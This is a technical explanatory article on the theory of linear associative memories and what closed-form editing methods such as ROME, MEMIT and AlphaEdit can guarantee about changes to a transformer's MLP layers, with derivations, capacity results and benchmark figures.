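# What closed-form edits to language models can and cannot guarantee, by the theory of linear associative memory

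## Linear associative memory and the layer that is edited

Model editing changes particular answers of a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining it. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) by passing vectors through a long series of matrices, and its weights are the numbers in those matrices. People edit models to correct errors and replace outdated facts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, also include safety-related behaviour among the things that may need updating in a deployed model.

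One family of methods calculates the change with a closed-form formula. The best-known are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) and AlphaEdit. All three treat a matrix inside the model as a linear associative memory, which researchers have studied since the early 1970s. Because the memory is linear, one can calculate what it returns for any input, including inputs that nobody stored. One can therefore also calculate how an edit changes the matrix's output for each input. Whether these results carry over to the model's answers is harder to determine and depends on what the matrix does inside the model.

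### Storing pairs in one matrix

A linear associative memory is a matrix W that returns a stored value vector v when multiplied by the matching key vector k, so that Wk ≈ v. Two papers set out the idea. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wanted an alternative to the holographic memories then under discussion. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modelled one group of neurons projecting to another, where each connection changed in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends.

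Both arrive at the same storage rule. For each pair, form the outer product vkᵀ, which is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Then add these matrices up:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Retrieving a value takes one multiplication of the matrix by its key. Suppose the keys are k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and the values are v₁ = (5, 0) and v₂ = (0, 10). Both keys have length 1, and they are orthogonal because their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The outer product v₁k₁ᵀ has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), v₂k₂ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (8, −6), and their sum W has rows (3, 4) and (8, −6). Multiplying W by k₁ gives (1.8 + 3.2, 4.8 − 4.8) = (5, 0), which is exactly v₁. Multiplying W by k₂ gives (0, 10), which is v₂. In each multiplication, the row from the other pair contributes zero.

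The reason is visible when the sum is written out for a query with the stored key kⱼ:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼᵀkⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

For keys of length 1, the first term is the wanted value. The other terms are the other stored values, each weighted by the overlap of its key with the query. These weights are all zero when the keys are orthogonal. If k₂ is replaced by (1, 0), whose overlap with k₁ is 0.6, the plain sum returns the wrong value. W then has rows (3, 4) and (10, 0), and the query k₁ returns (5, 6) instead of (5, 0). The unwanted 6 is 0.6 times the 10 in v₂. Kohonen called this unwanted contribution crosstalk. Anderson described the output as the associated pattern plus a calculable amount of noise.

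The same arithmetic allows recall from an imperfect key. In a simulation, Kohonen stored two patterns on a grid of 140 cells, using 4,000 randomly placed connections, and queried the memory with fragments. A fragment that correlated highly with a stored pattern recalled most of that pattern. Parts were missing because the random connections covered only part of the full matrix.

A different storage rule can remove the error from overlapping keys. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, the rule chooses the W that minimizes the total squared error ‖V − WK‖². The least-squares solution is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, a stand-in for the inverse that exists even when K is not square. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, K⁺K is the identity matrix, so WK = V and W recovers every value exactly from its key, however much the keys overlap.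 *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives both rules in this modern notation.

It helps to see where the correction enters. When the keys span the whole space, the solution can be rewritten as

W = VKᵀC⁻¹, with C = KKᵀ.

The product VKᵀ is the old memory, the plain sum of outer products. The least-squares memory is this product multiplied on the right by C⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions that many keys share. For the overlapping keys above, C (here the raw sum over the two keys) has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the corrected W has rows (0, 6.25) and (10, −7.5). This W maps k₁ to (5, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 10).

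Least squares requires knowing the keys, or at least C. The plain sum does not, since adding a pair means adding one more outer product. Once there are more keys than dimensions, the keys can no longer all be linearly independent. Least squares then minimizes the total error but in general leaves some of it, which raises the question of how many pairs the memory can hold.

Bau and colleagues applied this to deep networks that generate images. They treated one layer as a memory whose key is the feature vector at a single location and whose value is a small patch of output, and they changed one pair while disturbing the rest as little as possible. In a model trained on photographs of churches, one such change made trees grow from the tops of towers in every image the model produced. ROME applied the method to language models.

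### Keys and values in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds two contributions to it. Attention adds information from other tokens, and in most language models only from earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately.

In its original form the MLP has two matrices. The first projects the token's vector x into a wider space, typically four times as wide, and a nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry. The second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the original width. In symbols:

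k = σ(W_in x), v = Wk.

The key is the vector k that enters the down-projection, and the value is the vector v that comes out. The model adds v to the token's running vector. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

Newer models mostly use a gated MLP with three matrices. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer replaced the first matrix and its nonlinearity with two projections of x, passed one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplied the two entry by entry. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the matrices the gate, up and down projections, as most engineers do. SwiGLU is the common variant, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Gating changes little for editing. The key is now the product of the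 gate and up branches, but the map from key to value is still v = Wk, as Liang and colleagues note.

Only the last step, which multiplies the key by W to get the value, is linear. A theorem about W doesn't cover how the model computes the key from a prompt, which involves attention, nonlinear functions and all the earlier layers, or how it gets from the value to an answer, which involves all the later layers.

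In an earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) also call these layers key-value memories, but they treat each hidden unit of the MLP as one memory. Its key is a row of the first matrix, a fixed set of weights, and its value is the matching vector of the second matrix. A layer with 4,096 hidden units therefore holds 4,096 memories. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the training texts that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as texts about television shows or texts ending in the word "substitutes".

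In the linear-memory view, the key is the whole vector of activations that a particular text produces, and a single association is spread over the entire down-projection. This view and the unit-by-unit description fit the same computation, since Wk is a weighted sum of the columns of W. But the finding that single units respond to recognisable patterns does not show that the layer stores facts as pairs of whole vectors. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of units per layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every single unit in it.

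### Why the last token of the subject

An editor must choose which token to read the key from. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the earliest position at which the whole name is available. The name is split into "Space", "Need" and "le", so the key comes from "le".

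They support this choice with experiments using a procedure they named causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they record all internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model tends to stop predicting "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

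Across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. The MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Attention mattered more near the end of the prompt, which fits the idea that MLPs look up properties of the subject and attention later copies them to where the answer appears.

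Two details in the appendix weaken the case for one token and one layer. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so the MLP figures come from restoring runs of ten neighbouring layers. The last token is also not always decisive, since the trace pointed to "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and to "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

The key also varies with the text before the subject, so Meng and colleagues average it over several short random texts that each end in the subject's name. Without that averaging, their overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

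In a left-to-right model, words that come after the subject cannot affect the key, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was built in" produce the same key at "le". Liang and colleagues describe the key as encoding subject and relation together, but this can be true only of relation words that come before the end of the subject. Information about the relation that comes later has to be encoded in the value. Meng and colleagues find the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when prompted for the city, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". They use the formula only after this search, to write the value into W.

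### How researchers score an edit

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Success, which many papers call efficacy, means the edited model answers Paris to the prompt used for the edit, "The Space Needle is in the city of". Generality is the share of reworded prompts, such as "The Space Needle can be found in", on which it also answers Paris. Locality is the share of prompts outside the edit's intended scope on which the model's behaviour is unchanged. For example, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle.

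The two main test sets are CounterFact and ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two rewordings, and up to ten prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. ZsRE is an older question-answering set; when used for editing, each record has a statement, a rewording and an unrelated fact. *LSTMem* (2026) still uses ZsRE, reporting the same three measures for Qwen3.5-2B.

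On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. By that standard, unedited GPT-2 XL already succeeds on 22.2% of the false statements. ZsRE is stricter and requires the new answer to be the model's top choice, but its test of locality is weak because it uses random unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues found that every editor they tried scored between 23% and 25% on this test, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. Edits are more likely to damage facts about neighbouring subjects, and CounterFact was designed to detect that damage.

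CounterFact's rewordings vary the sentence around the subject and put unrelated text in front, but they keep the subject's exact wording. Since the key depends only on the text up to the end of the subject, a good score is weak evidence that the edit works for prompts that name the subject in another way.

### The memory hypothesis and the evidence for it

Any matrix can be regarded as a linear associative memory. If we choose some keys and call the matrix's outputs for them the values, the matrix stores those pairs without error. Meng and colleagues proposed the stronger hypothesis that training stores facts in the middle MLP layers as pairs, with a representation of the subject as the key and the subject's properties as the value. They also conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact equally well.

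In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the MEMIT paper, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) assume that training left W at the least-squares optimum for the pairs it stores. The formulas don't need this assumption if the aim is only to preserve what the layer returns now, because W fits its own current outputs perfectly by definition. They do depend on a second assumption, that a random sample of inputs can represent the keys worth preserving. Nobody has a list of the keys a model "stored" in training, so editors estimate C from ordinary text. For ROME, the sample was 100,000 key vectors from Wikipedia, taken at every token and not just at names, so an input unlike anything in Wikipedia has no particular protection.

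Besides causal tracing, the original evidence for the hypothesis was that edits built on it worked. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, and it did best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with generality highest around layer 18 of 48. They then compared it with fine-tuning of a single MLP layer, on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL:

| | Success | Generality | Locality (neighbouring subjects) |
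|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These are strong results for a method that changes one matrix. They show that the rest of the model will use a key-value pair written into that matrix, but not that training had stored the old fact there in the same form.

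Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew, traced each one separately, and edited it at a range of layers. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the finding held when Hase and colleagues changed the tracing method, the editing method, the measure, the model and the data.

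The evidence supports the claim that one can write a new key-value pair into the down-projection and have the model use it. Some recent work still treats a broader claim as settled. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), for instance, describes MLP layers as "shown to function as linear associative key-value memories". The algebra of the edit holds whether or not the broader claim is true, since it concerns only W and the keys that reach it. But if the original fact is not stored in that matrix, writing a new value there may leave the old one intact elsewhere.

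## How many associations fit, and how they interfere

Adding a key-value pair to a linear associative memory generally makes it return the other values less accurately. Capacity is therefore the number of pairs a memory can hold before its error passes a stated tolerance. It depends on how much the keys overlap, on the storage rule, and on what counts as an error.

### Crosstalk in the plain sum

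When keys have length 1, querying a plain sum of n pairs with the stored key k_m returns the wanted value plus crosstalk:

Wk_m = v_m + e_m, where e_m = Σ (kᵢᵀk_m) vᵢ, summed over every i other than m.

The squared length of the crosstalk e_m is a double sum over pairs of stored values:

‖e_m‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (kᵢᵀk_m)(kⱼᵀk_m)(vᵢᵀvⱼ).

If the values are orthonormal (orthogonal to each other and of length 1), every term with i ≠ j is zero, which leaves the sum of the squared overlaps, Σ (kᵢᵀk_m)². The same holds on average when the values are independent random vectors of length 1 with mean zero.

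For keys that point in independent random directions in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is easy to find. Rotate the coordinates so that k_m lies along the first axis. Its overlap with another key kᵢ is then just the first coordinate of kᵢ. The d squared coordinates of kᵢ add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. With n − 1 other keys, the mean squared crosstalk is

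E‖e_m‖² = (n − 1)/d.

The wanted value has squared length 1, so once n slightly exceeds d the crosstalk is on average as large as the value itself.

*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely the output points in the direction of the right value, and arrives at the same sum of squared overlaps. For unrelated values, the cosine of the angle between the output and the right value is about 1/√(1 + crosstalk), with crosstalk measured as squared length. The paper studies memories that first convert each key into R random features, which adds (n − 1)/R to the crosstalk. If the original keys hardly overlap, a cosine of 0.95 takes about 9.3 features per stored pair. More features shrink only this added term. Reducing the overlap between the original keys requires different keys or a different measure of similarity.

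### The limit for any set of keys

Random keys are not the best possible, since d orthogonal keys give no crosstalk while d random keys give a mean squared crosstalk of almost 1. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that holds for every set of keys. The paper describes an external memory for language models, but its theory applies to the plain sum in general.

The argument uses the n × n matrix of all overlaps, G = KᵀK, which has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero because the keys have d dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/d, which it reaches when d eigenvalues each equal n/d. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared overlaps between different keys total at least n²/d − n, an average of at least n/d − 1 per key.

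If the values are orthonormal and every pair has equal weight in the sum, the mean squared crosstalk can stay within ε² for at most d(1 + ε²) keys, however the keys are chosen. For d = 1,024 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1,280 pairs. Random keys reach the same level of crosstalk at 257 pairs, about a fifth as many.

The limit assumes orthonormal values. More than d orthonormal values need more than d dimensions, but in a transformer the value usually has fewer dimensions than the key. The limit still applies to the average crosstalk if the values are independent and random with mean zero, but not if they resemble one another systematically.

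### Keys that resemble one another

Text about related subjects tends to produce related keys. Abdulla and colleagues simulated this with artificial keys in 1,024 dimensions. In their topic-correlated set, one direction common to all keys accounts for 4% of each key's squared length, one of 64 topic directions accounts for 30%, and the rest is random. They compared these keys with isotropic ones, which point in random directions, and with a centred set, made by subtracting the mean key and then rescaling each key to length 1.

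| Keys | Capacity at ε = 0.5 | Mean squared crosstalk, n = 1,024 | Mean squared crosstalk, n = 4,096 | Right value ranked first, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 257 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| Topic-correlated | 58 | 4.20 | 17.30 | 99.5% |
| Topic-correlated, then centred | 101 | 2.57 | 10.17 | 100% |

The capacities equal 1 + ε²/m, where m is the mean square of the measured overlaps. The crosstalk this theory predicts was within 6% of the simulated value in every configuration tested.

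The fall in capacity from 257 to 58 follows from the recipe. Apart from random variation, two keys from the same topic overlap by about 0.34 and any other two by about 0.04. Only one pair in 64 shares a topic, but because the overlaps are squared, these pairs add 0.34²/64, or about 0.0018, to the mean squared overlap. The common direction adds about 0.0016 and random variation about 0.0010. The total is roughly four and a half times what isotropic keys would give. Centring recovers only part of the lost capacity because it removes the overlap due to the common direction but not the overlap due to shared topics.

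Closed-form editors estimate the key covariance C without subtracting a mean. A direction common to most keys therefore has a very large second moment in C, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives it less weight. This serves a similar purpose to centring, but it also gives less weight to other directions that many keys share, including those of common topics.

Interference between similar keys can also be much larger than the average. Removing the pair (k_m, v_m) from a plain sum changes the output at another key kⱼ by exactly −(k_mᵀkⱼ)v_m. Abdulla and colleagues deleted 50 pairs from a memory of 1,024 and compared the outputs before and after. The median change was 1.8% for topic-correlated keys and 1.2% after centring. For the neighbour most similar to the deleted key, the average change was 16.1% before centring and 18.4% after. Centring therefore lowered the total interference but did not protect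 the nearest neighbour. None of these changes altered which value ranked first.

### Ranking the right value first

At 4,096 topic-correlated keys, the crosstalk is about four times as long as the wanted value, yet the last column of the table shows that the right value still ranked first for all but about 20 keys. The ranking uses nearest-value decoding, which takes the inner product of the output with each candidate value and picks the value with the largest product.

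This works because the crosstalk spreads over many directions, while each score measures it along only one. If the values are random and have D dimensions, crosstalk of length ‖e‖ changes a typical score by only about ‖e‖/√D. If D is also 1,024, crosstalk of length 4.2 changes a typical score by about 0.13, whereas the right value contributes 1 to its own score. The largest of 4,096 such changes is around 0.5. A key from the same topic also adds its overlap of about 0.34 to the score of its own value, so a few wrong values score almost as high as the right one.

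Two recent papers work out how far this can go. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, assume independent Gaussian keys and values, all with d dimensions and length close to 1, and require the right value to rank first for every stored key. A wrong value's score then has a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times as big. Setting this equal to 1, the score of the right value, gives

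d² = 2n ln n.

They proved that this is a sharp threshold when d is large. With fewer pairs, some matrix ranks every right value first with high probability, but with more pairs, no matrix does.

The plain sum does worse, needing d² to exceed 8n ln n, because the right value's own score also fluctuates. A few keys with unusually low right scores fail long before the typical key does. Barnfield and colleagues reached the better threshold by keeping the plain sum for most of the coordinates and using a small reserved block to raise the scores of the keys that fall short. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that matrices trained by gradient descent behave similarly. Near capacity, training raises the right scores to just above the strongest competitor's, and these scores vary much less than in the plain sum.

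One can also relax the criterion and ask only that the right value be in the top 10% of candidates. Barnfield and colleagues trained a memory to make the right value's score beat the average of the top-scoring tenth of its competitors, which is enough to put it in that tenth. For large d, such a memory succeeds for all but a vanishing share of keys up to about n = 0.25d². With d = 1,024, the number of pairs depends heavily on the criterion and on the kind of memory:

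| What counts as success | Memory | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared crosstalk of at most 0.25 | Plain sum, isotropic keys | 257 |
| Right value first, for every key | Plain sum | about 14,000 |
| Right value first, for every key | Best possible matrix | about 49,000 |
| Right value in the top 10%, for nearly every key | Matrix trained for this | about 258,000 |

The lower three rows are rough because they come from formulas for very large d. In simulations, the best matrix holds more associations than its formula predicts, and the correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise 49,000 to around 70,000. A correction of that size is still far too small to close the thousandfold gap between the first row and the last, so a capacity figure means little unless its criterion is stated.

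Correlation between keys also affects the best matrix less than it affects the plain sum. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the keys come from a Gaussian distribution with correlated entries, W can include a correction for the correlation, and the threshold stays the same. This requires the keys to vary in every direction. It also applies only to a single Gaussian distribution, so it doesn't cover keys clustered by topic.

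Guarantees for a particular set of keys are much weaker than these results for random keys. Abdulla and colleagues give a test, calculated from the overlaps, that can certify that nearest-value decoding will succeed for a given key. With orthonormal values and equal weights, it certifies every key that isn't identical to another, because v_m then has the largest coefficient in the output. In their simulations with random values, it certified none of the keys, although the right value ranked first for at least 98% of them.

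It isn't obvious which criterion suits a language model. A transformer adds the down-projection's whole output, including crosstalk, to the token's running vector without first picking the nearest stored value. It ranks candidate tokens only after the last layer. Good ranking in a single matrix is therefore encouraging, but later layers may still respond to crosstalk that doesn't change that ranking.

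### Exact storage and noisy keys

So far the query has always been an exact stored key, but in a transformer the key varies with the surrounding text. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this variation in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They inserted MLPs of different widths, each storing a set of facts, into a small one-layer transformer. A wide enough MLP ranked every right value first when queried with the exact keys. The whole transformer still made mistakes until the right values led by a clear margin, because attention supplied only approximate keys. These keys became less accurate as irrelevant tokens were added to the input.

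Least-squares storage removes crosstalk at the exact keys, for up to d linearly independent keys, but it makes the output more sensitive to noise in the input. For example, two keys of length 1 with an overlap of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, while their values, if orthonormal, are √2, or about 1.4, apart. A linear map that sends each key to its value must also send the midpoint between the keys to the midpoint between the values. Moving the input 0.1 from one key toward the other therefore moves the output by about 0.7.

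For random keys one can calculate the average effect. Let the n keys be the columns of K, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so that each key has length close to 1. Query the least-squares memory W = VK⁺ with k_m + ξ, where ξ is noise of length ‖ξ‖ that is equally likely to point in any direction. Since W returns v_m exactly for k_m, the output is

W(k_m + ξ) = v_m + VK⁺ξ.

The last term is the output noise. When the values are independent with mean zero and length 1, the cross terms between them average out, and the expected squared length of VK⁺ξ over the values is ‖K⁺ξ‖². Averaging over the direction of ξ then gives

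E‖K⁺ξ‖² = (‖ξ‖²/d) · tr[(KᵀK)⁻¹],

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For Gaussian keys, KᵀK follows a Wishart distribution, and a standard result for its inverse is that each diagonal entry averages d/(d − n − 1). There are n of them, so

expected squared output noise = ‖ξ‖² · n/(d − n − 1).

This holds for n below d − 1. When d is large, the squared length of the output noise equals that of the input noise at n = d/2 and is nine times as large at n = 0.9d. At n = d − 1 its expected value is infinite, even though the keys are still linearly independent and recall from exact keys is perfect.

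The plain sum amplifies noise less than least squares does. Its output noise has an expected squared length of ‖ξ‖² · n/d, but it also has crosstalk of about n/d even without noise. For large d, least squares therefore has the smaller total error when ‖ξ‖² is below (d − n)/n. At n = d/2, least squares is better until the noise is as long as the key, but at n = 0.9d it is better only until the noise is a third as long.

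Stiles and Denq (1985), in *On the Effect of Noise on the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse Associative Memory*, ran simulations and found that noise could grow greatly as n approached d. They traced this to the inverse of the product of the key matrix with its transpose, which can become arbitrarily large even when the keys are linearly independent. Noise shrank when each value was the key itself, because the least-squares matrix is then a projection onto the space spanned by the stored keys and removes any noise outside it. The down-projection in a transformer maps keys to different vectors, so it doesn't have this protection.

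Murakami (1987), in *An Improvement on the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse Associative Memory*, traced the noise problem to directions along which the keys hardly vary, where KKᵀ has small eigenvalues. Dropping those directions reduces the noise, but the memory can then no longer distinguish keys that differ only along them. Raghunath and Cherkassky (1994), in *Noise performance of linear associative memories*, found that errors in the keys at the time of storage significantly degrade least-squares storage but leave the plain sum relatively unaffected. All these results concern the average over a whole memory, but noise around a single edited key follows a different formula.

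Hopfield networks, an alternative that John Hopfield described in 1982, can clean up a noisy query. They store patterns as resting points of a nonlinear process that starts at the query and moves step by step towards a stored pattern. Giorlandino and colleagues note that the original network holds only about 0.14d patterns, while newer "dense" versions can hold exponentially many. One modern form takes a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that grow exponentially with each key's similarity to the query, so the closest key dominates. A single linear layer can't do this because W(k + ξ) is always Wk + Wξ, so it adds the same response to the noise whichever stored key is nearest. Abdulla and colleagues compared a linear memory with a modern Hopfield memory on about 3,450 stored associations in 1,024 dimensions, using clustered keys, noisy queries and questions that took two to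 four retrievals. The linear memory answered about 2% of the questions correctly and the Hopfield memory 76–78%, which rose to 100% after the researchers deleted outdated facts that competed with newer ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of noise, clustering and chained retrievals, and the Hopfield memory has to keep every key and value explicitly instead of compressing them into one matrix.

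### When keys far outnumber dimensions

Nothing keeps the number of keys in a language model below d, since almost every new text produces new ones. In GPT-2 XL each key has 6,400 entries, and ROME estimates C from a sample of 100,000 keys. With more than d keys, no matrix can in general give every key a freely chosen value. The least-squares matrix is then a linear regression of the values on the keys, as Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) pointed out in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*.

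How well a regression fits depends on whether the values follow from the keys. Suppose they don't, and the values are again independent and random with length 1. The matrix K⁺K then projects an n-dimensional space onto only d dimensions, and the rest of the values is error. The mean squared error per pair is 1 − d/n. With ten times as many keys as dimensions it is 0.9, hardly better than the error of 1 from a memory that always returns zero. Sensitivity to noise is low again at this load, but only because the memory responds so weakly to any one key. By the same Wishart calculation, the expected squared output noise is ‖ξ‖² · d/(n − d − 1), about a ninth of the squared input noise at n = 10d.

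A trained layer can do better if similar keys have similar values. The keys for two cities may overlap, for example, and later layers may use much the same information about both. Zhang and colleagues show that when values are correlated, retrieval accuracy depends jointly on the overlaps among keys and among values. Interference from a neighbour with a similar value partly pushes the output in the right direction, but it can still blur the difference between the two values. Garcia and colleagues found that the margin shrinks most when the facts a query activates are also those whose values are easiest to confuse with the right one. A layer could therefore represent accurately that something is a city, but much less precisely which country it is in.

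The blending becomes explicit in an identity that Garcia and colleagues use. Choose any set of keys that spans the space, let vᵢ = Wkᵢ be the layer's present output for each, and let C = KKᵀ be the raw sum over the set. Then for every query q,

Wq = Σ vᵢ (kᵢᵀC⁻¹q).

To check the identity, substitute Wkᵢ for vᵢ. The sum becomes W(KKᵀ)C⁻¹q, which equals Wq. The output for any query is therefore a weighted sum of the outputs at the chosen keys, where each weight is the key's whitened similarity to the query and can be negative. The identity holds for every matrix and every spanning set of keys, so it is not evidence that training stored those particular pairs.

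A single pair counts for little in a large regression. When q is one of the chosen keys, k_m, the weight on its own output is k_mᵀC⁻¹k_m. These weights add up to d over the whole set, so they average d/n, which is 6.4% for 100,000 keys with 6,400 entries each. Replacing one value in such a sample and refitting the whole matrix by ordinary least squares would therefore move the output at that key by only 6.4% of the intended change on average. To make the model use the new value, an editor has to give the new pair far more weight than an ordinary data point gets in the regression.

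## What the closed-form update guarantees

ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value v* exactly at the edited key k*. Among all the matrices that do this, it selects the one that changes the layer's outputs for ordinary text least. MEMIT allows a small error at k* so that other outputs change less, and AlphaEdit restricts the edit to directions that are nearly absent from the keys of ordinary text.

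### ROME and exact insertion

Write the edited matrix as W + ΔW, and let r = v* − Wk* be the residual, the change that the edit must make at k*. The columns of K are the keys sampled from ordinary text, and C = KKᵀ is their raw sum. The edit changes the output at a sampled key kᵢ by ΔWkᵢ, so the total squared disturbance over the sample is ‖ΔWK‖². ROME solves this problem:

minimize ‖ΔWK‖² subject to ΔWk* = r.

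In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers. They attach a vector of multipliers Λ to the constraint. Setting the derivative of ½‖ΔWK‖² − Λᵀ(ΔWk* − r) with respect to ΔW to zero gives

ΔWC = Λk*ᵀ.

If C is invertible, then ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by k* and applying the constraint gives r = Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which determines Λ. The update is therefore

ΔW = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

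The objective is convex, so the closed-form solution is the minimum. The update is a single outer product, which is why the method has "rank-one" in its name. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update, because the constant cancels.

To find the disturbance, write ‖ΔWK‖² as tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) and substitute the update:

‖ΔWK‖² = ‖r‖² · (k*ᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)² = ‖r‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

ROME guarantees that the layer returns v* at k*, with the smallest total disturbance over the sampled keys of any change to W that achieves this. The disturbance is small when k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is large, which happens when k* points in directions that are rare among keys from ordinary text.

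This limits only the total, and the change at a single key can still be large. Suppose the sample consists of ten keys, nine equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Let k* = (0.6, 0.8). The simplest exact update, rk*ᵀ, changes the output by 0.6r at each common key and by 0.8r at the rare one, so the squared changes add up to (9 × 0.36 + 0.64)‖r‖² = 3.88‖r‖². With ROME's update, k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, and the total falls to ‖r‖²/0.68 = 1.47‖r‖². The output changes by less than 0.1r at each common key but by 1.18r at the rare key, which is more than the change at k* itself.

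The same is possible at a realistic size. In GPT-2 XL, kᵀC⁻¹k averages 0.064 over the 100,000 sampled keys, as calculated earlier. If k* has that average value, the total disturbance is about 15.6 times ‖r‖². Spread evenly over the sampled keys, it would change each output by 1.25% of the length of r. But the total is also consistent with fifteen keys receiving the whole edit and the others hardly any of it. The change at a particular key depends on its whitened similarity to k*.

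### MEMIT and partial insertion

MEMIT inserts many pairs at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the edited keys and the columns of R their residuals. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues replace ROME's constraint with a penalty on the error at the edited keys:

minimize ‖ΔWK₁ − R‖² + tr(ΔW C₀ ΔWᵀ).

Here C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the sampled keys. With λ = 15,000, their setting for GPT-J, ordinary text has the weight of 15,000 typical keys and each edit has the weight of one. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so

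ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single edit in a single layer, this simplifies. Let β = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. Multiplying k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ by (C₀ + k*k*ᵀ) gives (1 + β)k*ᵀ, so k*ᵀ(C₀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹/(1 + β). Therefore

ΔW = r(C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + β), and ΔWk* = r · β/(1 + β).

This is ROME's update multiplied by β/(1 + β). At β = 1, the layer receives half of the residual, and the disturbance is a quarter of ROME's. At β = 9, the layer receives 90% of the residual, and the disturbance is 81% of ROME's.

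β averages d/λ over ordinary keys, where d is the number of entries in a key. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists λ = 20,000 for GPT-2 XL, which gives an average β of 0.32. At that value, one layer would receive 24% of the residual. The last token of a name is probably a less typical key, so its β may be much higher.

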